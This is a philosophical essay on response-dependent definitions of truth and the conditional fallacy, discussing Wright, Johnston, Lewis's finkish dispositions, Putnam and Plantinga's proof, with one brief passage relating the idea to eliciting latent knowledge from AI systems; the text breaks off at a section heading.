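# Response-dependent definitions of truth and the conditional fallacy

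## Defining truth by what suitable judges would say

In philosophy, a response-dependent definition explains what it is for something to be the case by how suitable people would respond to it under suitable conditions. A response-dependent definition of truth makes that response a judgment: a statement is true just when people in a good enough position to judge would judge it true. Philosophers have proposed definitions of this type for colours, tastes, humour and moral value, and a few have proposed one for truth as a whole. The usual starting point is colour:

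*A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal viewers in normal light.*

Philosophers call a sentence of this form a biconditional because it joins two conditionals. The first is that if something is red, it would look red to normal viewers in daylight. The second is that if something would look red to those viewers in daylight, it is red. The second conditional rules out a green tomato that every normal viewer would see as red in daylight.

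### The parts of the definition

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gave the general pattern roughly as follows: x is P when, for any being of sort B, if that being met x under conditions C, it would respond in manner R. For red, B is people with ordinary colour vision, R is seeing the thing as red, and C is good light. Small changes in these entries give different definitions. Crispin Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, an Oxford lecture of 1987, considered a similar biconditional for humour, that a thing is funny if and only if it tends to amuse people. He left open whether to write "many", "most" or "normal" before "people", a choice that matters because a joke can amuse many people without amusing most of them.

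Specifying the conditions takes the most work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Wright's later conditions for colour require the surface to be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight and the concept of the colour in question, and have no doubt that all these conditions hold. She needs the concept because nobody can judge whether a thing is blue without the concept of blue, but having it does not tell her the colour of any particular thing.

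Wright also changed the response. Nausea, amusement or a thing's looking square seemed to him too crude for subjects such as morality or people's intentions, so he let the response be a judgment, the endorsement of a statement. Concepts that fit this version are judgment-dependent: the best judgments help to settle what is true. With judgment as the response, the pattern can cover any statement. Let p be the statement, and let C be the ideal conditions, meaning the circumstances, including the judge's own knowledge and abilities, under which a judgment is supposed to count. Then:

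*p is true if and only if, were C to obtain, the judges would judge that p.*

This is the simple subjunctive definition of truth. It looks circular because p stands on both sides. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, a survey of the field, argued that the circle is often harmless. If we define the good as what certain people would judge to be good, rather than as what they would approve of, goodness appears on both sides of the definition. But the second time it appears only inside a description of someone's state of mind, and a person's judging a thing good is a different fact from its being good. Yates did worry, however, that it is hard to see what the judge is judging unless something already settles which things are good.

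The definition is more directly circular when applied to statements about beliefs. Suppose Ann believes it will rain if and only if a good interpreter would credit her with that belief. The interpreter's verdict is also a mental state with content, so the definition explains facts about minds in terms of other facts of the same sort. Yates took this objection from the philosopher Alex Byrne.

### Red and square

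A biconditional can be true without defining anything. A liquid is acidic, roughly, if and only if it would turn blue litmus paper red, but chemists had to discover this, and being acidic does not consist in affecting litmus paper. Defenders of response-dependence therefore claim that their biconditionals are also a priori, meaning that anyone who has the concept can know them without investigation. Some add that they are necessary, meaning that in no possible situation does one side hold without the other. A truth can be necessary without being a priori. On the usual view, water is necessarily H2O, but nobody could have known this without doing chemistry.

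Any such biconditional can be made trivially a priori by describing the judges and conditions in a way that guarantees the right verdict. Yates illustrated this with shape. A thing is square if and only if, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, it would look square to people able to identify shapes accurately by sight. Wright accordingly demanded what he called substantiality, which means describing the judges and conditions without simply requiring that the judges get the answer right. If the biconditional for square instead specifies good light, a clear view and statistically normal eyes, it may well stay true, but we would have to check, for instance with a ruler. Defenders claim that the biconditional for red remains a priori after the same substitution. A spectrometer can measure which wavelengths a surface reflects, but people had to settle by looking which of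 those readings to call red.

The contrast is much older than this vocabulary. Galileo, Boyle and Descartes drew versions of it, and the English philosopher John Locke gave it the names still used today in the late seventeenth century. Shape, motion, solidity and number are primary qualities, which things have regardless of what anyone perceives. Colour, taste, smell and sound are secondary qualities, which Locke took to be powers in things to produce experiences in us.

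### What "would" means

Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never dissolves. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, Carnap, Goodman and Quine supported one traditional analysis of such dispositions, on which sugar is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The condition "it would dissolve if someone put it in water" is a subjunctive conditional. It differs from the "if" of elementary logic, which makes any conditional with a false "if" part true. If we used that weaker "if" to define a thing's colour by how it looks when someone looks at it, a tomato that nobody ever looks at would count as both red and green.

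On the standard account of subjunctive conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the situations where A holds that are otherwise most like the real one. Suppose Maria missed her train by two minutes and says she would have caught it if she had left home five minutes earlier. We imagine the same morning, with the same timetable and the same walk at the same pace, except that she leaves five minutes earlier. She reaches the platform in time, so she is right. A flood on the line would have stopped her, but there was no flood that morning, so we ignore situations with one because they differ from the real morning more than her leaving earlier requires.

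On the subjunctive definition, a tomato in a dark cupboard is red now if it looks red to normal viewers in the situations most like ours in which they see it in daylight. A ripe tomato in a world without eyes would also be red, because it would have looked red had normal viewers been there to see it. The definition therefore doesn't commit anyone to the common view that nothing would have been coloured if no sentient creatures had ever evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives that view as its example of mind-dependence. The definition does assume that bringing in the viewers doesn't change the tomato's colour. Anyone who overlooks cases where such an assumption fails commits the conditional fallacy.

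### The order of explanation

Even an a priori biconditional leaves open which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, the title character proposes that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The biconditional is true on either answer. Euthyphro chooses the first, and Socrates points out that being loved by the gods is then something that happens to pious acts and does not explain what makes them pious. Present-day discussions, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, usually assign Euthyphro the second answer because his definition needs it.

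Wright asked the same question about red and square. The judgments of normal viewers about what is square at best reflect a shape that the thing has independently of them. With red, he thought there is a case for saying that the judgments settle which things are red. His 1987 lecture traced the difference to the word "normal". If normal viewers are those who see as most of us do, then our responses make a thing red. If a normal viewer is one whose capacity to detect red is working without hindrance, then redness comes first and the viewer's judgments have to match it. Both readings use the same sentence and can treat it as a priori. Wright credited the observation to Mark Johnston, who had called the first reading "projective" and the second "detective". Wright suspected that the contrast does not quite match Locke's division between secondary and primary qualities.

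If ideal judges would judge that p only because p is true, then their verdict is an excellent sign that p is true, but a definition of truth based on that verdict does not explain what makes p true.

### The revival around 1990

Johnston, Wright and Philip Pettit gave the idea its present form, with different aims. Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), for concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, concepts of our responses under specified conditions. Michael Smith's contribution shows why such theories were attractive in ethics. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to motivate us, and motivation seems to require desire, which is distinct from belief. If believing that an act is right is believing that we would favour it under suitable conditions, and favouring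 is a kind of desiring, the connection between moral judgment and motivation is less mysterious.

Yates, drawing on Johnston, added another benefit, which is that one can hold that moral truths are never beyond human ability to discover without holding the same of truth in general. Johnston, however, came to think that few of our concepts are response-dependent. We want to say that a tomato's being red causes it to look red. But if being red is just a disposition to look red, then looking red is a manifestation of that disposition, and it is doubtful that a disposition can cause its own manifestation.

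Pettit's version avoids this difficulty because it is about how words come to refer to things. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit (2005) says that people learn "red" by relying on how things look. Since they mean to talk about one common property, they discount the circumstances in which their impressions differ. The word then refers to whatever property produces the remaining looks, perhaps a physical pattern of reflected light. Speakers can know the biconditional a priori because of how the word got its reference. The property may still be independent of viewers, so a realist about colour can accept the account and consistently say that redness causes things to look red.

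Wright thought that one could be a realist about some subjects and not others, and he wanted tests of objectivity that would show how far the truth about each subject is independent of our opinions. The order of explanation was one such test. By the end of the decade, philosophers were applying the biconditional well beyond colour, and Pettit's *A theory of normal and ideal conditions* (1999) lists aesthetic, moral and modal concepts (those of possibility and necessity) among its common applications.

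### Ordinary judges and idealized ones

For colour, the suitable judges can be ordinary people. Wright deliberately chose statistically normal conditions, such as a dull summer day. Few philosophers would treat morality or history in this way, because a whole society can be mistaken about either. Yates quotes Simon Blackburn, who says that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible, but would only mean that everyone had deteriorated.

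The natural remedy is to idealize the judges, for example by supposing that they know all the relevant facts and make no mistakes in reasoning. Such judges may not exist, and under some idealizations could not exist, so the definition depends entirely on what they would say. We also risk repeating the trick with "square". If we idealize the judges until, by stipulation, they cannot err, the biconditional is true but doesn't explain what they are right about.

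A separate choice is who counts as normal in situations other than our own. Yates imagines surgery that swaps everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If red is whatever looks red to the people who are normal at the time, grass is red the next morning, though the grass itself hasn't changed. If "normal people" means people as they actually are now, grass stays green and merely looks red. Many philosophers prefer the second description. Yates did not share their intuition about colour but was less sure about moral value, where the first description would let a change in our feelings make cruelty good.

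The same form of definition can be applied to artificial intelligence. An AI system may predict some part of the world very well using concepts that no human has. Its ontology, the set of concepts and variables in which it represents the world, may not contain the things we ask about in our own words. This difficulty arises in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned. Someone might propose that the correct answer is the one we would give if we had learned the system's concepts. We would need those concepts before our judgment could count, just as Wright's observer needed the concept of blue before she could judge that a thing was blue. The proposal is a simple subjunctive definition in which we are the judges and the conditions C are a course of learning that nobody has taken.

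## How idealizing the judge can change the fact being judged

The subjunctive definition worked for the tomato in the dark cupboard because opening the cupboard does not change the tomato, but inspection does change some things. Suppose Helen's blood pressure is normal all day but rises sharply whenever a doctor measures it, which is known as the white-coat effect. Suppose also that we define high blood pressure by the judgment of competent doctors, so that Helen's pressure is high if and only if such doctors would judge it high were they to measure it. When she is at home reading, her pressure is normal, but by the definition it is high, because doctors would judge it high if they measured it.

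The doctors would correctly report a pressure that was high because of their visit. Better training or a more accurate instrument would not help, since the doctors would only measure the raised pressure more exactly. The definition is at fault because it makes a fact about a morning without doctors depend on what would be true on a morning with them.

### Shope's diagnosis

Robert Shope (1978) named this mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. He thought that many philosophers of the time had made it and that, surprisingly, nobody had yet described it clearly. Someone commits the conditional fallacy by explaining a statement p with a subjunctive conditional, "if A were the case, B would be the case", while overlooking that the truth of p would change if A were the case. As a result, p can wrongly count as false if it is true now but would be false if A were the case.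 It can also wrongly count as true if it is false now but would be true if A were the case, as with Helen's high blood pressure.

Shope drew his main illustrations from the theory of knowledge, including work by Roderick Chisholm, Roderick Firth and Keith Lehrer. Suppose, as a simplified definition, that a person is justified in believing something if and only if she would believe it were she to reflect carefully on all her evidence. Rose is absent-mindedly folding laundry and believes, with good reason, that she is not reflecting carefully on anything. If she did reflect carefully on her evidence, she would notice that she was doing so and drop the belief. The definition therefore wrongly implies that her belief is unjustified now. It also wrongly implies that Rose is justified, while folding laundry, in believing that she is reflecting carefully, because she would believe this if she were.

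Shope also found the fallacy in ethics. He cited John Rawls's definition of "good", accounts of prima facie obligation (an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it) and some theories that define what is right by the reactions of an ideal observer. Suppose, to simplify, that an option is good for a person if and only if he would want it were he fully informed and reasoning well. Dan has chest pains and doesn't know why, so a scan would be good for him. If he were fully informed, he would already know what the scan would show and would not want it, so the definition implies that the scan is not good for him. But the scan is worth having only because Dan is ignorant, and idealizing him removes his ignorance. A fully informed Dan might also want to treat himself at home, because he would know exactly which drug to take and how much. The definition then implies that home treatment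 is good for the actual Dan, who would be guessing. Some moral philosophers have responded by making the fully informed person an adviser to the actual one.

### The shy chameleon and the electro-fink

These examples involve people's knowledge and states of mind, which we would expect to change if their knowledge improved. The trouble also arises for colour, where response-dependent definitions look strongest. In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark. When it senses that someone is about to put it where people can see it, it instantly blushes bright red. If being green means that normal viewers would see the thing as green in good light, the chameleon isn't green even in the dark, since any viewer would see it as red. Johnston held that it is green until it blushes.

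Johnston pointed out that our own eyes contain something like a shy chameleon. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the retina, is crimson in near darkness. Light bleaches it, first to yellow and then to transparency, so good viewing conditions destroy the colour a viewer is trying to see. We know it is crimson only because we can look at it in light too weak to bleach it.

C. B. Martin published a similar case for dispositions in 1994. On the simple conditional analysis, also used for solubility, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, connected to a dead wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes the wire live. Current would therefore flow on contact, so the analysis wrongly implies that the wire is live before anything touches it. On its reverse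 cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead the moment anything touches it, so the analysis wrongly implies that the wire is dead before contact. Schrenk (2010) writes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the conditional is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the disposition.

A disposition is finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. The lack of a disposition is finkish if the test would produce the disposition. Lewis popularized the terms in *Finkish Dispositions*, where he accepted Martin's refutation and said that it had been folklore among philosophers long before Martin published it.

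Lewis also considered how someone might resist it. On this reply, we should suppose only the event itself and leave the past alone, as with Maria's missed train. The chameleon blushes because it senses people coming. If we suppose that someone sees it at noon but keep the preceding minutes as they were, with nobody on the way, the chameleon has no warning and the viewer sees green. The same reply covers anything that has to anticipate its test. For a machine that reacts instantly, the reply is that nothing in nature does so and that our intuitions about such fantasies are weak evidence.

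Lewis answered with a slower device. Killing someone by electric shock takes a certain current for a certain time. Suppose we fit a live wire with a fast circuit breaker. When someone touches the wire, current begins to flow, but the breaker trips and the person survives. So the wire would not electrocute anyone who touched it, even though, on Lewis's view, it is disposed to do so until someone touches it. The example requires neither foresight nor instantaneous causes. Reaching a judgment also takes time, and a fact can change while the judge is still gathering the evidence. For example, a judge who needs a long look at rhodopsin in good light will finish only after its crimson has gone.

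### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that a more carefully chosen conditional could still explain dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who likes a certain glass and resolves that if anyone ever strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. Until then, he does nothing to the glass, which is an exact duplicate of other, fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis concluded that this glass is fragile too, because a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties (those it shares with any perfect duplicate, whatever its surroundings) together with the laws of nature.

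He also assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, a property of the thing that would join with the stimulus to bring about the response. For a glass, this might be the way its molecules hold together. If anyone struck the sorcerer's glass, it would lose that property. But we can still ask what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept the property anyway. The two questions have different answers, and there is nothing odd about that. If Maria had run for her train, she would have tripped. If she had run and not tripped, she would have caught it. Both statements can be true together, although the second describes a less likely run. Lewis built his definition on a conditional like the second one:

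*A thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it met with S and kept B for long enough, S and its having B would together cause R, with B being everything that the thing itself contributes to the cause.*

The sorcerer's glass passes this test because it would break if someone struck it and it kept its present structure. The last clause deals with things that finkishly lack a disposition. Suppose a glass has half of what it needs to break, and a blow would instantly supply the other half. The half it already has would help cause the breaking but would not be the glass's whole contribution, so the glass does not count as fragile before the blow.

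A simpler proposal is to hold fixed everything about the glass. Lewis rejected it because a glass whose intrinsic character doesn't change cannot bend, compress or vibrate when struck, and so cannot break. We must therefore hold fixed only the basis of its fragility and let the rest change.

The same repair works for colour. In the dark, the chameleon's pigment is arranged in some way, and if someone saw the chameleon while it still had that arrangement, it would look green. Johnston's own solution was similar. On his account, a thing has such a disposition when it has intrinsic features that would cause the response, leaving aside cases where something interferes in certain ways he described. He took the chameleon to show that the simple conditional is too crude an account of dispositions, but he thought that colours could still be dispositions to look a certain way.

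### What the repair leaves out

Holding the basis fixed doesn't help when the basis would have stayed the same anyway. Johnston described a fragile glass cup with packing inside that leaves its structure alone but stops it from deforming far enough to shatter. When someone strikes the cup, it keeps the basis of its fragility but doesn't break, so by Lewis's definition it isn't disposed to break when struck. Johnston called this masking. His example for colour is an object with a green surface whose interior glows such a bright orange that nobody would ever see the green.

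The opposite problem is mimicking. Suppose an angel is offended by a garish gold chalice and resolves to shatter it if anyone drops it. Gold cups don't shatter when dropped, so the chalice isn't fragile. Yet its garishness and the fall would together cause it to break, by provoking the angel, and Lewis's definition doesn't require us to mention outside causes such as the angel. The chalice therefore seems to qualify as disposed to break. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, reports that Bird and Choi used masks and mimics as counterexamples to Lewis, and examines various ways to defend conditional analyses against them.

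Lewis had anticipated part of this. A poison is disposed to kill those who swallow it, but people who also take the antidote survive. Lewis preferred to describe the stimulus more fully, as swallowing the poison without its antidote, rather than say that the antidote masks the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dispositions calls this a two-step approach. We first replace a word like "poisonous" with an exact stimulus and response, and then ask what it is to be disposed to give that response to that stimulus. To discuss mimics, Lewis imagined a man who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish that makes it. He accepted that the dishes are disposed to end up broken if someone strikes them while this man is within earshot. He thought that whether we should call them fragile depends on what sort of breaking the word covers.

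This is a reasonable way to treat poison, where we can name the antidote. It is less convincing as a general policy because the list of things that might interfere is endless. If we replace the list with "in the absence of anything that would stop it from breaking", we get the same problem as with "square", where the conditions guarantee the right answer. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises a different objection, arguing that Choi's and Gundersen's attempts to rescue the simple analysis itself both fail for similar reasons.

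Chance causes another difficulty. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek discusses things that have a disposition but might not display it when the stimulus comes. If a glass might survive a blow by luck, it is hard to maintain that it *would* break, even if we hold its structure fixed. Hájek considers such cases entirely familiar and counts them against both Lewis's analysis and the simple one.

Lewis deliberately excluded some cases from his account of dispositions. In one, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither and who will make anyone who bothers Willie regret it. Lewis denied that this gives Willie a disposition to harm people, because the protection comes from an intrinsic property of his brother. Lewis may be right about dispositions, but "it is dangerous to bother Willie" is true, and a definition of truth has to cover it as well as statements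 about glass.

The repair requires keeping the basis of a disposition in place while we imagine the test. Its most serious limit is that many statements do not ascribe dispositions, and some have nothing we could keep in place. For example, we cannot imagine observers looking at the chameleon to check whether "nobody is looking at the chameleon" is true while keeping fixed whatever makes it true. We could instead hold the truth of p itself fixed, and say that p is true if and only if judges would judge that p if C obtained and p kept its actual truth value, but then we would need to know what it is for p to be true before we could apply the definition. According to Lewis, Martin gave a similar warning about dispositions, that if we say "other things being equal" and then spell out which things, we end up listing the disposition we set out to define.

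### The general result

*The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa 2006) treats the problem as one for conditional analyses generally. It opens with a passage from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*. For Ryle, saying that a sleeping man knows French means, among other things, that he would respond sensibly if someone spoke to him in French.

The logic behind the fallacy is short, and it does not depend on chameleons. Write "C □→ p" for "if C were the case, p would be the case", and Jp for "the judges judge that p". Suppose the simple subjunctive definition holds in every possible situation:

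*p if and only if (C □→ Jp)*

1. Take any situation in which C already obtains. Of all the situations where C obtains, the one most like it is that situation itself. So "C □→ Jp" is true there exactly when Jp is true there.
2. The definition also holds in that situation, because it holds in all of them. So wherever C obtains, p is true exactly when the judges judge that p.
3. Now take our own situation, where C may not obtain. By the definition, p is true here if and only if the judges judge that p in the nearest situations where C obtains. By step 2, they judge that p in those situations exactly when p is true in them. It follows that:

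*p if and only if (C □→ p)*

In words, p is true if and only if it would be true if C obtained. Anyone who accepts the definition as a necessary truth must therefore deny that bringing about C could change whether p is true. The derivation doesn't depend on what J stands for, so the same consequence follows if we replace a glance with a considered verdict, or an ordinary judge with a perfect one. Alvin Plantinga used closely related reasoning to argue that ideal conditions must always obtain.

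The derivation rests on assumptions that someone could question. *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* treats the fallacy as a family of arguments and uses model theory, the mathematical study of what makes formal sentences true or false, to identify the philosophical commitments behind them. One assumption is that the definition holds necessarily. Step 1 also combines two rules about conditionals. The first is that if C obtains and Jp would be true if C obtained, then Jp is true. Hardly anyone doubts this rule, and it is enough on its own to show that p cannot be false now and true if C obtained. The second is that if C and Jp are both true, then Jp would be true if C obtained. Some philosophers reject this rule because a coin that I tossed and that landed heads need not be one that *would* land heads if I tossed it. Without the second rule, we can no longer show that p cannot be true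 now and false if C obtained.

Rejecting the rule does little to help the definition of green. The chameleon is green in the dark, but accurate viewers would judge it red, which refutes the definition even without the derivation.

The definition also assumes that C could obtain. On a common view, every subjunctive conditional with an impossible "if" part is true, so if no judges could ever meet the conditions, the definition would make every statement true, along with its denial. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, discuss rival views on which all such conditionals are false or only some are true. They still conclude that definitions of truth by what suitable inquirers would believe cannot escape every version of the fallacy without a radical revision of logic.

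A better reply is to accept the derivation but note that it refutes only conditional analyses of statements that C would disturb. A defender of the conditional analysis of dispositions can therefore analyze a different statement. Hájek distinguishes "the wire is live" from "the wire is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it". He argues that finkish cases refute the conditional as an analysis of the ordinary word "live" but not of the longer phrase. On this view, the dead wire on Martin's machine is disposed to conduct when touched, because it would conduct if touched, but it isn't live.

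I find no comparable move for truth in general. We could introduce the phrase "high when a doctor measures it" for Helen's blood pressure, and the doctors' judgment would fit that phrase perfectly, but we wanted to know whether her blood pressure is high.

### When the definition is safe

The simple subjunctive definition gives the right result for p when C's obtaining is independent of p and the judges in C get p right. Independence here means that p would keep its actual truth value if C obtained. When both conditions hold, the judges in the nearest situations where C obtains judge that p if p is actually true, and do not if p is actually false.

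A definition can pass the independence test and still fail because the judges cannot judge correctly. Saul Kripke imagined a shade called killer yellow, which instantly kills anyone who sees it. Looking at a killer-yellow disc does not change the disc, but no viewer survives to judge its colour. Lewis replied that the disc keeps its disposition to look yellow to viewers as they would be if seeing it did not kill them. Johnston's glowing object is similar, since its surface stays green while the orange light hides its colour. We can hope to fix such cases by choosing better conditions or hardier judges. Better judges would not help with the chameleon, because they would only be more certain that it was red.

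Independence has to hold for each statement separately, because the same C can affect the truth of one statement and not another. Speaking French to Ryle's sleeper does not teach him French, so his response is a fair guide to whether he already knew it. But speaking to him may well wake him. If we defined "awake" as "would answer if spoken to", a light sleeper would count as awake even while he was asleep.

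Idealizing the judge usually doesn't change facts about distant or finished events. Whether a volcano erupted ten thousand years ago does not depend on whether anyone now studies the ash. The risk is greater for facts about the judges, about what people know, and about anything that responds to attention. It also grows with the degree of idealization, because each difference between the ideal judge and actual people is another way for p to change. A viewer on a dull summer day differs little from actual people, but a judge who knows every relevant fact may differ enormously. "Nobody knows how many grains of sand are on this beach" is true, but a judge who knew every relevant fact could not truly say so, because that judge would know the number.

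To apply the test, we need a way to tell whether p is true when C does not obtain. For the chameleon's colour, we can compare the pigment in its skin before and after it blushes, and Helen can wear a monitor at home. Someone who defines all truth by ideal judgment has no such independent check, because on that definition whether p is true now consists in what the judges would say if C obtained. The definition itself therefore cannot reveal that C would have changed whether p is true.

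## The view that every truth is what ideal inquirers would believe

Some philosophers have applied the simple subjunctive definition to every statement that can be true or false. They aren't troubled by the lack of an independent check on ideal judgment, because they doubt that the idea of such a check makes sense.

Philosophers usually trace this view to Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century American pragmatist, who equated truth with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed" on by everyone who investigates. Peirce predicted that people who start from opposed opinions will reach the same one if they keep investigating. The view philosophers now call Peircean is only that investigators would agree if they could pursue inquiry to an ideal limit, which they may never reach. Wright (2000) drew this distinction in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* and knew of no passage in which Peirce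 clearly stated the second view.

The two views differ over facts that have left no trace. Suppose two sisters in a prehistoric camp woke at slightly different times one morning. No future investigation will settle who woke first, so by Peirce's prediction no opinion is fated to be agreed on. On the conditional view, there is still a truth about who woke first if inquirers with enough information would agree.

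Other theories of truth lead to similar definitions. Rea (2000), in *Theism and Epistemic Truth‐Equivalences*, cites William James, for whom true ideas are those we can validate and corroborate, and Brand Blanshard, for whom truth consists in the coherence of our ideas. Rea argues that each theory implies that the truths are what rational beings would believe if they met certain conditions, such as having coherent beliefs or reaching the end of inquiry.

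### Why truth should not outrun all possible evidence

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known modern defence in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He opposed what he called metaphysical realism, the view that the world is a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that truth is a correspondence between our words and those objects. According to Wright, the consequence that Putnam most clearly rejected was that a theory could be ideal by every standard we have and still be false. Suppose a theory of some disease predicts every case and fits the rest of science, and no further observation or argument could improve it. A metaphysical realist must allow that the disease might work in some other way. But no possible observation would favour the alternative, so it is hard to say what we would be supposing about the disease.

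Michael Dummett, a British philosopher whose thinking often ran parallel to Putnam's, approached the question through language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such arguments. The first is that nothing in how people speak and behave shows that their sentences are linked to facts beyond all evidence. The second is that nobody could have learned a language that depended on such links. A child learns "it is raining" on occasions when she and her teachers can tell whether it is raining. Some realists hold that "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon" is definitely true or definitely false, even if no evidence could bear on it. Dummett thought that if truth requires the possibility of knowledge, we have no right to assume this.

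Putnam could not equate truth with what our present evidence supports, because a jury can convict an innocent man on excellent evidence. He proposed that truth is an idealization of rational acceptability, so a true statement is one we would be justified in accepting in ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which we never encounter but which help us understand real surfaces. He added that we cannot be absolutely certain that we have come close enough to ideal conditions.

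In *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), Putnam complained that readers had taken him to mean a single situation ideal for answering every question. To judge the statement "there is a chair in my study", he said, it is enough to be in the study with the lights on or daylight coming in, with good eyesight and a clear mind, and to look. He suggested dropping the word "ideal" and talking about better and worse situations for judging particular statements.

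This version still allows truths that nobody will ever know. Wright discusses whether Lizzie Borden, whom an American jury acquitted in 1893, killed her parents with an axe. The evidence may now be too thin to settle it, but a witness in the house could have judged correctly. The witness would have used the present tense, but the judgement would still answer our question about the past. Similarly, you can check whether a man is standing behind you by turning round, even though he is no longer behind you once you have turned.

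Wright concluded that the view excludes only some kinds of unknowable truth. It allows for the many truths that escape us through bad luck, because our lives are short, our senses detect only part of what is there, or we are in the wrong place. It rules out facts that no inquirer could reach from any position, such as facts about an external world that we know only as the hidden cause of our sensations.

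Putnam had given up the view by the early 1990s. In lectures published in 1994, he said that the sentence about Lizzie Borden, if true, is true simply because she killed her parents. He also suggested that "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials" might be unverifiable even in principle. Wright replied that a good enough theory of how intelligent life arises, together with enough information about the cosmos, could support a verdict even if we can never collect that information. On Wright's account, Putnam needed to change the definition but could have kept the link between truth and evidence.

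### The judges' own existence

The statement "no ideal judge exists" is, as far as anyone can tell, true. Under the simple subjunctive definition, its truth depends on how ideal judges would judge it if there were any. They would know that they existed and would judge the statement false, so by the definition it is false now.

Wright used almost the same example, "ideal conditions will never obtain", and called the result obviously unacceptable. Ideal judges would be right to reject the statement, since it would be false if they existed. This is the conditional fallacy again, and the fact that changes is whether the judges exist.

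Weakening the definition does not avoid the problem. Timothy Williamson suggested to Wright that even the best perceivers might occasionally go wrong for no discoverable reason, as an expert cyclist might fall off on a good road. We could therefore define a truth as something that ideal judges would usually believe. But ideal judges would usually believe that they exist, so the definition still implies that "no ideal judge exists" is false.

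A defender might instead keep only half of the definition, that if p is true, ideal judges would believe it, and drop the claim that whatever they would believe is true. Wright objected that ideal judges could then believe falsehoods, so an ideal theory could be false, which Putnam wanted to rule out. The remaining half also fails, because if "no ideal judge exists" is true, ideal judges would have to believe it, and they would not.

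### Plantinga's proof

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this difficulty into a proof in *How to Be an Anti-Realist*, his 1982 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. "Antirealism" here means the view that truth is what suitable inquirers would believe in suitable conditions. Brogaard and Salerno reconstruct the proof in thirteen lines and report that Plantinga credited the idea behind it to Ernest Sosa.

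In the version below, C is the statement that ideal conditions obtain, including that there is a suitably placed judge. As before, "□→" is the subjunctive conditional and Jp means that the judges judge that p, so JC means that they judge that ideal conditions obtain.

1. Necessarily, for every statement p, p if and only if (C □→ Jp). *This is the definition, which a theory of what truth is must hold to be necessary.*
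2. Necessarily, C if and only if (C □→ JC). *Substitution: C is itself a statement, so it can replace p.*
3. C if and only if (C □→ JC). *Axiom M: whatever is necessarily true is true.*
4. Suppose that C. *An assumption, which line 7 will discharge.*
5. C □→ JC. *Modus ponens on lines 3 and 4: from "if A then B" and A, infer B.*
6. JC. *Modus ponens for subjunctive conditionals, on lines 4 and 5.*
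7. If C, then JC. *Conditional introduction: assuming C led to JC.*
8. Necessarily, if C, then JC. *Closure: whatever follows from necessary truths alone is necessary, and line 7 rests only on line 2.*
9. C □→ JC. *From the strict to the subjunctive conditional: if JC holds in every possible situation where C holds, it holds in the nearest ones.*
10. C. *Modus ponens on lines 3 and 9, reading line 3 from right to left.*
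11. Necessarily, line 8 is true. *Axiom 4, which belongs to the modal system S4: whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary.*
12. Necessarily, C □→ JC. *Closure, applied to the step from line 8 to line 9.*
13. Necessarily, C. *Closure, applied to lines 2 and 12.*

According to lines 4 to 8, if ideal conditions obtained, the judges would believe that they did. Lines 9 and 10 use the definition to get from this harmless-sounding claim to the conclusion that ideal conditions obtain now. The general result in the last section gives the same conclusion more quickly. If p is true exactly when it would be true if C obtained, we can put C in place of p. C would trivially be true if C obtained, so C is true.

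Wright's simplified version stops at line 10, a result he thought bad enough. Plantinga continued to line 13 and drew a theological conclusion. Human beings might never have existed, so if some ideally placed judge must exist, that judge isn't human. The judge would also believe all and only truths, since under the definition truths are whatever is believed in ideal conditions, and those conditions always hold. The post by exapologist (2009) quotes the end of the address, where Plantinga says that we can sensibly be antirealists "by being theists".

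Wright answered with a parallel case. Realists can agree that the truths are exactly what an omniscient being would believe. Suppose we express this as "p is true if and only if, were there an omniscient being, that being would believe p". If we substitute "there is an omniscient being" for p, the same proof shows that such a being exists. But a remark about what omniscience means should not be enough to prove that God exists. The correct formulation is that if there were an omniscient being, it would believe exactly what would *then* be true.

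### Conditions chosen for each statement

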